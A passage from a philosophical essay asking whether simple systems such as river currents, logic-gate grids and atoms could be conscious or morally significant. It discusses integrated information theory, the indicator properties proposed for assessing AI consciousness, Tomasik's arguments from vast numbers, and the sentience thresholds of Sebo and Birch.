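which is less than 200 milliseconds however large p is. So three neurons can agree on one of as many states as we like in a fifth of a second. Real neurons couldn't keep this up, since the seventh vote would last only 1.6 milliseconds, about as fast as a neuron can fire. That limits each cluster to something like 128 states. But the measure itself includes no speed limit, so the example still works against the measure.

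Herzog and colleagues argue that a lack of attention, cognition or size doesn't explain why a very small network would not be conscious. A second small group of cells could supply attention through one extra input. A pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people can, but it is presumably not conscious. They also imagine a row of 10¹⁰ neurons, each connected only to its neighbours, and see no reason to think it a better candidate for consciousness than a row of three.

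Herzog and colleagues say that similar points apply to higher-order theories, but they don't describe a small network that meets those theories' criteria, and it would take more than two neurons to monitor a perception and revise a belief. Their argument also relies on our reluctance to call small networks conscious, and they offer no separate evidence that this reluctance is justified. Most of the theorists they criticize share it, so the argument works well enough against those theorists. Herzog and colleagues think features such as recurrence and complexity are necessary for consciousness, and they offer the small networks as a benchmark for any theory that claims to have found what is sufficient.

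### A circuit that outscores a brain

The small networks would have very little consciousness, if any. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, Aaronson argues that integrated information theory can make simple systems more conscious than people, without limit. He would not object if it made them only slightly conscious.

He calculates Φ as follows:

1. Divide the system into two parts, A and B.
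2. Set A at random, hold B fixed, and measure in bits how much B's next state varies.
3. Do the same with A and B swapped, and add the two results.
4. Repeat this for every possible division, and find the one with the lowest total in proportion to the size of its smaller part. The total for that division is Φ.

A system of two neurons that copy each other can be divided in only one way, with one neuron in each part. Setting either neuron at random makes the other's next state vary by 1 bit. Adding the two directions gives 2 bits of integrated information (Φ).

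Aaronson then describes a circuit that takes in n numbers, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial, and evaluates the polynomial at n points, using clock arithmetic with p hours, where p is a prime number larger than n. With two numbers and a seven-hour clock, the outputs are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂. If x₁ is random, the second output is equally likely to be any of seven values, which is log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits. If x₂ is random, the same is true of the first output, so the total is 5.6 bits, the most this system could have. In larger versions, each part also depends on the rest as much as possible.

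This creates a tie in step 4, because every division does equally well in proportion to its size. Aaronson breaks the tie by keeping half of the outputs and repeating each of them. Then

Φ = (n/2) log₂ p

He points out that he had to reduce the real integration to raise the official score, and he takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the definition.

If n is 10¹⁴, log₂ p is at least 46.5 and Φ is at least 2.3 × 10¹⁵ bits. A system of n on/off parts can have a Φ of at most n bits. So if we treat each of the brain's 10¹⁴ connections as on or off, the circuit's Φ is more than 20 times the highest a brain could have. Yet the circuit only evaluates a polynomial, much as a DVD player does when it corrects errors caused by scratches.

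Aaronson's circuit doesn't need to connect every part to every other, which might be impossible in a real circuit. It can use an expander graph, in which each gate has as few as three wires, but the wires are spread out so that any group of gates affects a larger group. Aaronson also answers the objection that his circuit runs only one way by saying that we can repeatedly feed its outputs back in as inputs.

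### Tononi's conscious grid

In his reply to Aaronson, Tononi accepted the conclusion and went further. According to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi holds that even a flat square grid of "exclusive or" gates is conscious. Aaronson estimates the grid's Φ at about √n for n gates. In a single line of gates, Φ stays tiny however long the line is.

A large enough grid would therefore have a higher Φ than a brain. To exceed the brain's ceiling of 10¹⁴ bits, the grid would need about 10²⁸ gates. With gates a ten-thousandth of a millimetre apart, it would be 10,000 kilometres on each side. Nobody can calculate the brain's actual Φ, but if it is far below that ceiling, a much smaller grid would be enough.

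Tononi defends the theory by arguing that common sense is a bad guide, as it was when people felt sure that the Sun went round the Earth. Aaronson replies by imagining a new thermometer that gives a lower reading for boiling water than for ice. We wouldn't conclude that we had been wrong about boiling water, because "hot" partly means whatever boiling water has more of than ice. He thinks the meaning of "conscious" is tied in the same way to familiar cases, such as people, who are conscious, and rocks, which are not.

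Tononi starts from features that he thinks every experience has, such as being unified, and asks what a physical system would need to support them. *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (Ellia, Hendren and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, calls it a fallacy to assume that science can deal only with objective properties. That may be right, but it doesn't give us a derivation of Φ, his measure of integrated information. Aaronson couldn't find one in the papers he read, and the definition had already been revised to version 3.0.

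Tononi's better evidence comes from the brain. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons and the cortex only 16 billion, yet people stay conscious after losing the cerebellum but not after losing the cortex. Tononi attributes this to the cerebellum's low integration, since its modules lack sideways connections to each other. Aaronson calls this argument ironic. If we can't rely on common sense to say that the grid is unconscious, he asks, how do we know that the cerebellum doesn't have a separate consciousness of its own?

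The cerebellum is also weaker evidence than Tononi needs. At most, it shows that consciousness is absent where integration is low, which would make integration necessary for consciousness. Aaronson accepts that it may be. But to show that the grid is conscious, Tononi needs integration to be sufficient, and every highly integrated system we know to be conscious is also a working brain, so these systems don't show that integration alone is enough.

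Of the four theories, integrated information theory gives the most support to the idea that a river could be conscious. A wide river is more like a grid than a line, since each patch of its surface affects the patches on every side. If the grid is conscious, we can't rule out the river just because it is simple. But Tononi also holds that overlapping systems can't each be conscious, so a small, tightly connected region of water might be conscious instead of the whole river.

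The theory also does not support the view that the river matters because of what it computes. Tononi and Koch say a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience next to nothing. If so, any consciousness a river had would not depend on its algorithm.

### Accept it, add something, or claim less

If a theorist's condition for consciousness fits a tiny system, the theorist can accept that the system is conscious, add another condition, or limit the theory to systems we already know are conscious. Any of these would be ad hoc if its only purpose were to save the theory.

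A theorist who accepts that very simple systems are conscious isn't being ad hoc if their theory implies it. Tononi accepts this, and Herzog and colleagues say that Lamme does too, for networks with an almost vanishing amount of consciousness. Herzog and colleagues ask what would happen if we connected two such networks of three neurons each. We can't tell from recurrence alone whether there would be one consciousness, two, or one for every loop, or how much "almost vanishing" is. Integrated information theory does give amounts, but anyone who based their moral concern on those amounts would have to save a large enough decoding circuit before a child.

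More seriously, accepting these implications removes a way of checking the theory. In *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* (2019), Aaronson points out that we have no independent measure of consciousness to test predictions against. If a theorist can also set aside our confident judgments about thermostats and grids, it is hard to see what evidence from outside the human brain could count against the theory.

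Adding a condition to a theory is reasonable when independent evidence supports the condition. No such evidence supports requiring a minimum number of neurons, and the cerebellum is evidence against this requirement, since it has four times as many neurons as the cortex but seems to contribute little to consciousness. Requiring an organized scene has better support, because Lamme already had reasons from human vision to connect recurrence with separating objects from their background. This requirement excludes the pair of neurons and the river, but it may not exclude much else. A short program can separate a dark square from a light background on a 25-pixel screen, so the theorist would need another condition to exclude the program.

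The experiments with flashed words best support a limited claim. People in them are awake and conscious whether or not they see the word, so comparing the two cases can show what makes the difference in a brain where everything else is already in place. The mechanism that makes the difference need not be even slightly conscious on its own, just as a light switch in a drawer gives no light. Butlin and colleagues similarly doubt that visual areas kept alive in a dish would be conscious, whatever loops they contained.

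We can't use a theory limited in this way to decide whether a river is conscious. Birch makes the related point about animals that evidence from humans can't show how far we may relax a sufficient condition for consciousness before it stops being sufficient. It would also be ad hoc to invoke the limit against a grid of logic gates and then use the same theory to show that an octopus is conscious. Tononi can't adopt the limit without giving up his central claim, which is about what consciousness is in anything that has it.

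### Fourteen indicators

Butlin and colleagues try to get some guidance from the theories without choosing among them. They list 14 "indicator properties", each of which some theory or theorist takes to be necessary for consciousness:

- Recurrent processing (2): loops in the handling of input, and organized, integrated representations of a scene.
- Global workspace (4): specialized systems working in parallel, a limited workspace with selective attention, broadcast to all the systems, and attention that lets the workspace consult them one after another.
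- Higher-order theories (4): perception that is noisy or shaped from the top down, monitoring that separates reliable perceptions from noise, beliefs and actions that follow the monitoring, and a smooth coding of qualities, in which similar ones lie close together.
- Attention schema theory (1): a model of the system's own attention that helps to control it.
- Predictive processing (1): input systems that use predictive coding.
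- Agency and embodiment (2): learning from feedback in order to pursue goals, especially competing ones, and modeling how outputs affect later inputs.

"Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence" (2023) lists properties, drawn from scientific theories of consciousness, for assessing AI systems. A system with more of these properties is a better candidate for consciousness, and the report concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate. Confidence that a system is conscious should depend on how closely it matches the properties, how good the evidence is for the theories behind them, and how likely it is that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness.

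Meeting a single indicator is weak evidence, because a property can be necessary for consciousness and still be common in things that aren't conscious. Butlin and colleagues say that many AI systems already have the loops. The effect on the odds is

odds afterwards = odds before × P(indicator | conscious) / P(indicator | not conscious)

Suppose every conscious thing has loops, and so do half of the unconscious things we might test. Finding a loop then doubles the odds that a system is conscious, say from one in a million to two in a million. Failing to find one would bring the odds to zero if we were certain that every conscious thing has loops. We can't double the odds 14 times for a system with all 14 indicators, because several of them come from the same theory and tend to occur together.

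Butlin and colleagues assume computational functionalism as a working hypothesis, without claiming to know it is true. They need the assumption because they state the indicators as computations and their evidence comes from human brains. They leave out integrated information theory because it conflicts with the assumption. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* defines biological naturalism as the view that consciousness needs a living substrate. If that view is correct, a system made of water pipes could have all 14 indicators and feel nothing. Their 2025 update, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, presents the method as a way of finding out what follows from any neuroscientific theory, including future ones. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports that the update extends the method beyond computational functionalism. But a list of computations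 still can't show whether computation is enough for consciousness, and *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* questions whether we are in a position to judge that any particular AI is conscious.

Someone who bases concern for the river on its computing already shares this assumption, so it doesn't make the test unfair to them. On a strict reading of the list, the river meets none of the indicators, because it has no input systems, representations or goals. If any loop counts as recurrence, the river meets one, at least above the weir. Tomasik's two-number learner learns from feedback, so it meets part of one indicator, which is more than the river does on a strict reading. Anyone who turns to Tononi's theory hoping for a better score has to give up the idea that the computing is what matters.

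### Findings that would change the case

Some discoveries about simple processes, or about brains, would make a real difference. These would strengthen the case that a river current or something like it is conscious:

- Separate regions of a current turn out to keep different records of a disturbance, and only one record at a time spreads to all the others.
- The water responds differently to a lasting change upstream and to random turbulence of the same size, and corrects itself when its first response was wrong.
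- Surgeons reconnect a small piece of cortex that had been cut off from the rest of a patient's brain, and the patient accurately reports experiences from the period when it was isolated. This would suggest that small networks need less support than the switch in the drawer.
- Someone calculates Φ for a stretch of river and finds that the whole scores higher than any of its parts. This would matter only to people who accept Tononi's theory.

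And these would weaken it:

- The same calculation shows that Φ is highest in tiny regions of water, so that on Tononi's theory the river as a whole has no consciousness.
- Loops in the visual areas stay just as strong in people under deep anaesthesia. Recurrence would then not be enough even in a brain.
- Someone's experience changes when the chemistry of the neurons changes but their signals stay the same. Matching the signals in water would then not be enough.

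Hydrologists would be astonished to find that river water has the features theories of consciousness require, because they can already predict floods without assuming it does. Experiments on brains are more realistic, and more likely to change our minds about rivers than more measurements of the flow.

### From consciousness to good or bad feeling

Even a strong case that the river is conscious would leave open whether anything could go well or badly for it. Butlin and colleagues point out that a system could be conscious and have only neutral experiences. None of their 14 indicators mentions pleasure or pain. In global workspace theory, a workspace can broadcast the color of a wall as readily as a burn, so the theory may explain why we become aware of the burn without explaining why it hurts. *From cacophony to hierarchy* mentions Campero's separate 2024 catalogue of computational indicators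 for experiences that feel good or bad.

The two questions multiply:

P(feels good or bad) = P(conscious) × P(feels good or bad | conscious)

Nearly every conscious person can feel good or bad, but we have no reason to assume the same of a conscious grid of gates. If we gave the grid a one in a thousand chance of being conscious, and a one in ten chance of feeling anything good or bad if it was, the chance that it had such feelings would be one in ten thousand, and we still wouldn't know which of its states felt bad.

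To persuade Aaronson that a grid of logic gates could be conscious, Tononi asked him to stare at a blank screen and notice how much the experience contains, with every point to the left or right of others, above or below them, near or far. Aaronson objected that the points on a rope are ordered too, and that seeing a wall is different from being one. If Tononi is right, the grid has something like the experience of empty space, and he adds that the relations that make up this space hold whether the gates are on or off. We get bored staring at a blank wall because we would rather be doing something else, but nothing in Tononi's account implies that the grid has any such preference.

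## How much evidence is enough

The claim that a river current certainly matters, but only to a tiny degree, is easy to confuse with the claim that it probably doesn't matter at all but has a tiny chance of mattering as much as a person. Similarly, a one in ten thousand chance that a grid of logic gates has feelings is different from a certainty that it has a ten-thousandth of a person's feelings.

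In a calculation the two can look identical. If a person counts as 1, then the current counts as

1 × w, if it certainly has the small weight w

p × 1, if it has the small chance p of full weight

and these are equal whenever w equals p. But they call for different evidence. The claim about weight depends on which rule we use to score resemblances to a mind, and Tomasik and Muehlhauser couldn't settle that by learning more about water. The claim about chance is a bet on a fact, such as whether the water feels anything, so evidence should move it. Someone who makes that bet should be able to say what finding would double the chance and what finding would halve it.

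### Atoms against people

Tomasik's argument from numbers is about weight. In an essay on Reducing Suffering, he points out that simple things are so common that they could outweigh people in total even if each one mattered almost nothing. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms, and Earth has roughly 10¹⁰ people. If each atom has 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person's sentience, then

10⁸⁰ × 10⁻⁷⁰ = 10¹⁰

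and the atoms together equal humanity. We can find the same break-even weight for anything we can count.

| | Number | Weight at which they equal humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Insects | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Bacteria | 10³⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Hydrogen atoms | 10⁸⁰ | 10⁻⁷⁰ |

This gives very little support for moral concern about rivers. A kilometre of river 50 metres wide and two metres deep holds 100 million litres of water, which contain about 6.7 × 10³³ hydrogen atoms. If each atom counts for 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person, that stretch counts for less than 10⁻³⁶ of a person. All the rivers on Earth hold roughly 2,000 cubic kilometres of water at any moment, and together they count for about 10⁻²⁹ of a person. For the one kilometre to count for a whole person, each atom would need a weight of 1.5 × 10⁻³⁴. The atoms in the universe would then outweigh humanity by a factor of more than 10³⁶, and rivers would be trivial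 compared with the stars.

We can also run the argument with chances instead of weights. Suppose each of the 10⁸⁰ atoms has a 10⁻⁷⁰ chance of mattering as much as a person. The expected number that matter this much is again 10¹⁰. If the chances were independent, the actual number would almost certainly be within a million of 10¹⁰, and we would be in nearly the same position as with the weights. But hydrogen atoms are all alike, so if one feels as much as a person, presumably they all do. There would then be a 10⁻⁷⁰ chance that all 10⁸⁰ atoms matter this much, and otherwise none would.

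Someone who always acts on the expected total will treat a tiny moral weight and a remote chance alike. Those who think it reasonable to ignore a sufficiently remote chance can ignore the chance that a river current matters, but this doesn't justify ignoring a tiny weight that is certain.

Tomasik sees a further problem with the version that uses chances. He thinks there is no fact about whether atoms are conscious, so we can be uncertain only about which values to adopt, and different values have no common unit. Suppose we are torn equally between two views. On one, all the atoms together matter 1,000 times as much as humanity, and on the other they matter a thousandth as much. If we call humanity 1, the expected value of the atoms is

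½ × 1,000 + ½ × 0.001 ≈ 500

If we set the value of humanity at 1, the expected value of the atoms is about 500. But if we set the value of the atoms at 1, the expected value of humanity is also about 500, so each seems to be worth 500 times the other. Philosophers call this the two-envelopes problem. Those who believe there is a fact about whether atoms matter morally can avoid it by using people as the unit, because a person's headache matters just as much whatever we learn about atoms.

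### Empty space and a very long time

Someone could pick a weight far below 10⁻⁷⁰, so that people outweigh atoms. Tomasik replies that physical processes will continue much longer than people will. He generously assumes that intelligent beings will keep computing for 10²⁰⁰ years, the longest estimate he found of when the last protons and neutrons will decay. Space will still contain about 10⁻⁹ joules of energy per cubic metre after that. On a common picture, pairs of "virtual" particles continually appear in it and vanish. He thinks that if ordinary particles matter slightly, these presumably do too.

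If the universe simply keeps expanding and cooling, these vacuum fluctuations never stop. To get a finite number, Tomasik stops the clock when we would expect a fluctuation to start a new big bang, after about 10^(10^(10^56)) years. That number has about 10^(10^56) digits, incomparably more than there are atoms to write them on. Comparing it with the years of intelligence gives

10^(10^(10^56)) ÷ 10^200 = 10^(10^(10^56) − 200)

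and subtracting 200 from an exponent that size makes no practical difference. Tomasik adds that his view of consciousness isn't essential here. Someone who thinks consciousness is all or nothing might give virtual particles a chance of only 10^(−10^(10^55)) of having it, and the vacuum would still dominate.

The argument works only if the fluctuations really happen, one after another. In 2014, the physicist Sean Carroll and colleagues proposed that they don't in the empty space of the far future. They argued that quantum possibilities turn into definite events only when something is out of equilibrium, and nothing there is. Aaronson has endorsed the idea. Tomasik grants that it would weaken his case, though he could still appeal to ordinary matter, which vastly outnumbers minds. Space must also stay in its present state for all that time, and Tomasik notes that it might decay into a different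 state within billions of years.

The same physics also predicts that, given long enough, fluctuations would occasionally assemble a working brain, which physicists call a Boltzmann brain. These would vastly outnumber all the minds that ever evolved. So someone who accepts the physics and cares only about human-like minds would find that fluctuations dominate their moral concern, even if they gave the vacuum itself no weight. Tomasik first took this as a sign that the physics was wrong, because if it were right, we should expect to be Boltzmann brains ourselves. By 2015 he had adopted a theory of how to reason about which observers we are, under which Boltzmann brains are not a problem.

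Rivers gain nothing from any of this. A river that flows for ten million years is as negligible beside the vacuum as humanity is.

### Chances with nothing behind them

Many people would reply that we shouldn't base a decision on a very small probability with no evidence behind it. Philosophers call arguments that rely on such probabilities Pascalian wagers, after Blaise Pascal's case for betting on God, and anyone can make up more of them. If we worry about a 10⁻⁷⁰ chance that atoms hate being near a dam, we should also consider a 10⁻⁷⁰ chance that they love it.

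Tomasik agrees that such wagers are brittle and that we should never take them at face value. But he no longer sees concern for physics as one random possibility among countless others. To him, it seems to follow from his view of consciousness, the standard forecast for the universe, and the belief that larger numbers matter more.

That is a fair answer from someone who claims a small weight. It doesn't help a person who rejects his view of consciousness but gives it a tiny probability just to be safe. No experiment could settle whether that probability should be 10⁻⁷⁰ or 10⁻⁹⁰, although the choice changes the total by a factor of 10²⁰. We can admit that we might be wrong about atoms and still decline to act on such a figure until something sets this possibility apart from its rivals.

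The weights are just as easy to choose. At 10⁻⁶⁰ each, the atoms together count as much as 10²⁰ people, and at 10⁻⁸⁰ they count as much as one person. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Tomasik has no numerical estimate for an electron. The number of things also depends on what we count. Tomasik remarks that each hydrogen atom contains a little world, since it is about 10²⁵ times as wide as the Planck length, below which the ordinary notion of distance may stop making sense. If we count regions of that size, each atom contains about 10⁷⁵ of them, and the break-even weight falls from 10⁻⁷⁰ to 10⁻¹⁴⁵.

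If the vacuum argument works, this freedom is mostly harmless, because almost any weight we would think to assign is enough. But we can't use the argument to choose between a tiny weight and zero, and the lack of a sharp boundary around consciousness doesn't rule out zero.

### Pleasant or painful

Even if we knew the weight, we wouldn't know what to do with it, because a simple process might as well be pleasant as painful. A commenter on an online forum called Felicifia argued that if grains of sand feel pain, we can't predict how or why, so we should treat the possibilities as balanced. With equal chances of +1 and −1, the expected value of each process is

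½ × 1 − ½ × 1 = 0

and 10⁸⁰ times zero is still zero.

Tomasik considered a similar argument in a 2006 email, but he now thinks that accepting it means giving up too soon. A little more thought might reveal an imbalance, and with so many atoms, even a slight one would matter. He also gives more weight to suffering, which creates an imbalance. If suffering counts double, each process has a value of ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½, so fewer processes would be better. He suspects that people stop thinking about the question because they don't want to conclude that they must spend their lives helping atoms.

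But this imbalance comes entirely from the values we put in. Someone who counted happiness double would get +½ and want as much physics as possible. Tomasik thinks a typical person who weighed the two would be about as likely to find more happiness than suffering in physics as the reverse. So he isn't sure that people who share his priorities should publicize the issue, since others might decide that physics contains more happiness than suffering and try to create more of it.

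It is just as hard to say which change would help. Tomasik wonders whether operations in the Sun are more painful than those in asteroids, and calls comparing them "almost an absurd task at present". He also suggests that the amount of sentience might depend on the amount of energy, in which case we couldn't change total sentience, because energy is conserved.

Even someone who was sure that friction hurts the water in a river would have little to go on in deciding what to do, and no clear reason to remove a boulder. When 100 cubic metres of water a second drop by one metre, gravity supplies about 980 kilowatts, and friction turns nearly all of it into heat. Without the boulder, the water would lose less energy at that spot but more somewhere else, because it would still fall the same distance. A dam with turbines would turn some of the energy into electricity, but that also becomes heat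 when people use it.

Tomasik would leave most of this to our descendants, who may understand physics well enough to change it for the better. Until then, he advises against policies whose value depends heavily on particular assumptions about sentience, such as rearranging rivers for the sake of the water.

### Dividing the effort

Tomasik doesn't let the arithmetic decide everything he does. He treats his moral views somewhat like parties in a parliament, an idea he takes from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, and gives each a share of his attention, resources and donations. He suggests this split:

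- 10 percent for clear suffering, such as that of higher animals in the wild
- 25 percent for insects and other creatures whose sentience is more doubtful but whose numbers are vast
- 40 percent for digital minds that people may create in the far future
- 25 percent for the most speculative questions, such as whether to care about physics

If a policy helps one party and hurts another, he imagines the two bargaining, so that each keeps what it values most and concedes the rest.

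Under this arrangement, a larger estimate of what is at stake doesn't increase a party's share. Even if the vacuum lasted a trillion times longer than Tomasik thought, concern for physics would still have only its part of the last quarter. The parties also don't need a common unit, so the two-envelopes problem doesn't arise.

However, the arithmetic does not support the specific shares. Someone who finds the case for physics weak could give it 1 percent, or nothing. Tomasik's example of how to use the last quarter is writing the essay, which takes nothing away from people who live beside a river.

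### One in a thousand, or a realistic possibility

A more common way to limit the influence of remote possibilities is to set a threshold. In *The Edge of the Moral Circle*, Sebo (2024) compares the threshold in his own book, *The Moral Circle*, with the one in Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience*. Sebo's threshold is numerical. He argues that if something has at least a one in a thousand chance of mattering for its own sake, we should give it at least some consideration in decisions that affect it. The chance can come from any plausible ground of moral concern, so he also counts the possibility that agency without feeling is enough. He leaves open whether a one in a million chance would also meet the threshold.

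Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, wants us to stop asking whether something is sentient and ask instead whether it is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review of Sebo's and Birch's books and one other, quote his definition. To be a sentience candidate, a thing must meet two conditions:

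- The evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible for policymakers to ignore.
- The evidence is rich enough for us to identify risks to the thing's welfare and to design precautions.

Birch's "investigation priorities" are systems that fall short of a "realistic possibility" of sentience but deserve research. Birch doesn't put a number on "realistic possibility", though Sebo thinks he means a probability higher than one in a thousand. Birch also excludes theories he considers merely speculative, such as the view that plants are sentient.

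Neither threshold was made for rivers, but we can apply both.

| | Sebo's threshold | Birch's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Adult insect | Meets it, at least for many species | Sentience candidate |
| Two-number learner | Probably falls short | Neither |
| River current | Falls short, unless we guess generously | Neither |

Birch counts all adult insects as candidates because they have a brain region, the central complex, that he thinks may support sentience. This region isn't fully developed in larvae, so he classes them as investigation priorities instead. He gives the most weight to behavior in which an animal seems to represent and compare risks and opportunities. Hermit crabs, for example, weigh the strength of an electric shock against the quality of the shell they would have to abandon.

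For AI systems, Birch looks for the features that theories such as global workspace theory require, and Tomasik's two-number learner has none. The learner also fails the second condition, because whether a reward is positive or negative doesn't show whether it would harm the learner. Sebo starts from a minimal ability to detect what is helpful or harmful and to pursue goals. The learner has this ability only faintly, if at all, which seems too little for a one in a thousand chance, though someone who shares Tomasik's sympathies might disagree.

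To estimate the river's chance, we have to multiply guesses. Someone might give panpsychism a one in 20 chance of being true, then a one in 50 chance that the experience would belong to the current and not only to its molecules, and a one in 100 chance that it would feel good or bad. The product is one in 100,000, well below Sebo's threshold. But someone more generous could choose one in two, one in ten and one in ten, which gives one in 200. We have no measurement that would show which estimate is closer.

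Birch's threshold is harder to meet by guesswork, because he asks for evidence. Nobody has found anything in a current like the crab's trade-off, and we don't know whether a dam would threaten the current's welfare or improve it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that an omnipotent God wouldn't be a sentience candidate either, since we have little idea what could threaten God's welfare. Their example suggests that a thing can fail Birch's second condition and still have feelings.

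### Caution in both directions

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that people can argue endlessly over what is "realistic" or "rich enough". Some scientists defend sentience in plants, and Birch sets their view aside as speculative while relying on brain-region theories that are less popular than network theories. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also question trade-offs, his favorite evidence, because a chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against control of the board, and our bodies make complicated trade-offs to keep us upright, mostly without our being aware of them.

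These are good objections where the evidence is thin or disputed, as it is for plants and insect larvae. They matter much less for a river current, because nobody has offered even disputed evidence of this kind for one.

Birch argues that we usually do more harm by treating a sentient being as unfeeling than by treating an unfeeling one as sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong answer that this depends on how often we make each mistake and how much harm it does. If we ban a kind of fishing to spare the fish, we risk the lives of the people who fish. Protecting a river could also put people at risk, since dams store drinking water and levees keep floods out of houses. Long and colleagues, who include Sebo and Birch, say that we can simply err on the side of caution only when one mistake is clearly worse.

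In the version of their review published in the journal *Ethics*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) also distinguish caution from ordinary expected-value reasoning. Giving up 1 unit to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 is a good trade, because the expected loss is 10. If the possible loss is 500, the expected loss is 5, so only a special principle of caution could justify giving up 10 to avoid it. The title of one of Sebo's chapters, "If you might matter, we should assume you do", sounds like such a principle. The reviewers doubt that he means it literally, since a one in a trillion chance of harm is too small to justify assuming that the harm will occur. They also find it unclear what entitles Sebo to say that he needn't devote his life to the microbes in his body.

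Their deeper worry is about what happens above the threshold. Suppose insects are 10 percent likely to be sentient, with a millionth of a person's sentience if they are. Then

10¹⁹ × 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹²

which is a hundred times the figure for humanity. Birch wants panels of citizens to decide which precautions are proportionate. If a panel represented interests by this sum, it would have a hundred members speaking for insects for every one speaking for people. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong see nothing in Birch's principles that justifies giving people more seats. They disagree with each other about what to conclude. One is tempted to think that humanity doesn't deserve the priority it usually gets, and the other would rather change the principles.

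A threshold determines which things we count, and how we treat them then depends on the numbers. If we lowered Sebo's threshold to one in a million, a current with a one in 100,000 chance of mattering morally would meet it. We would then owe the current some consideration, but we still wouldn't know whether to move the boulder.
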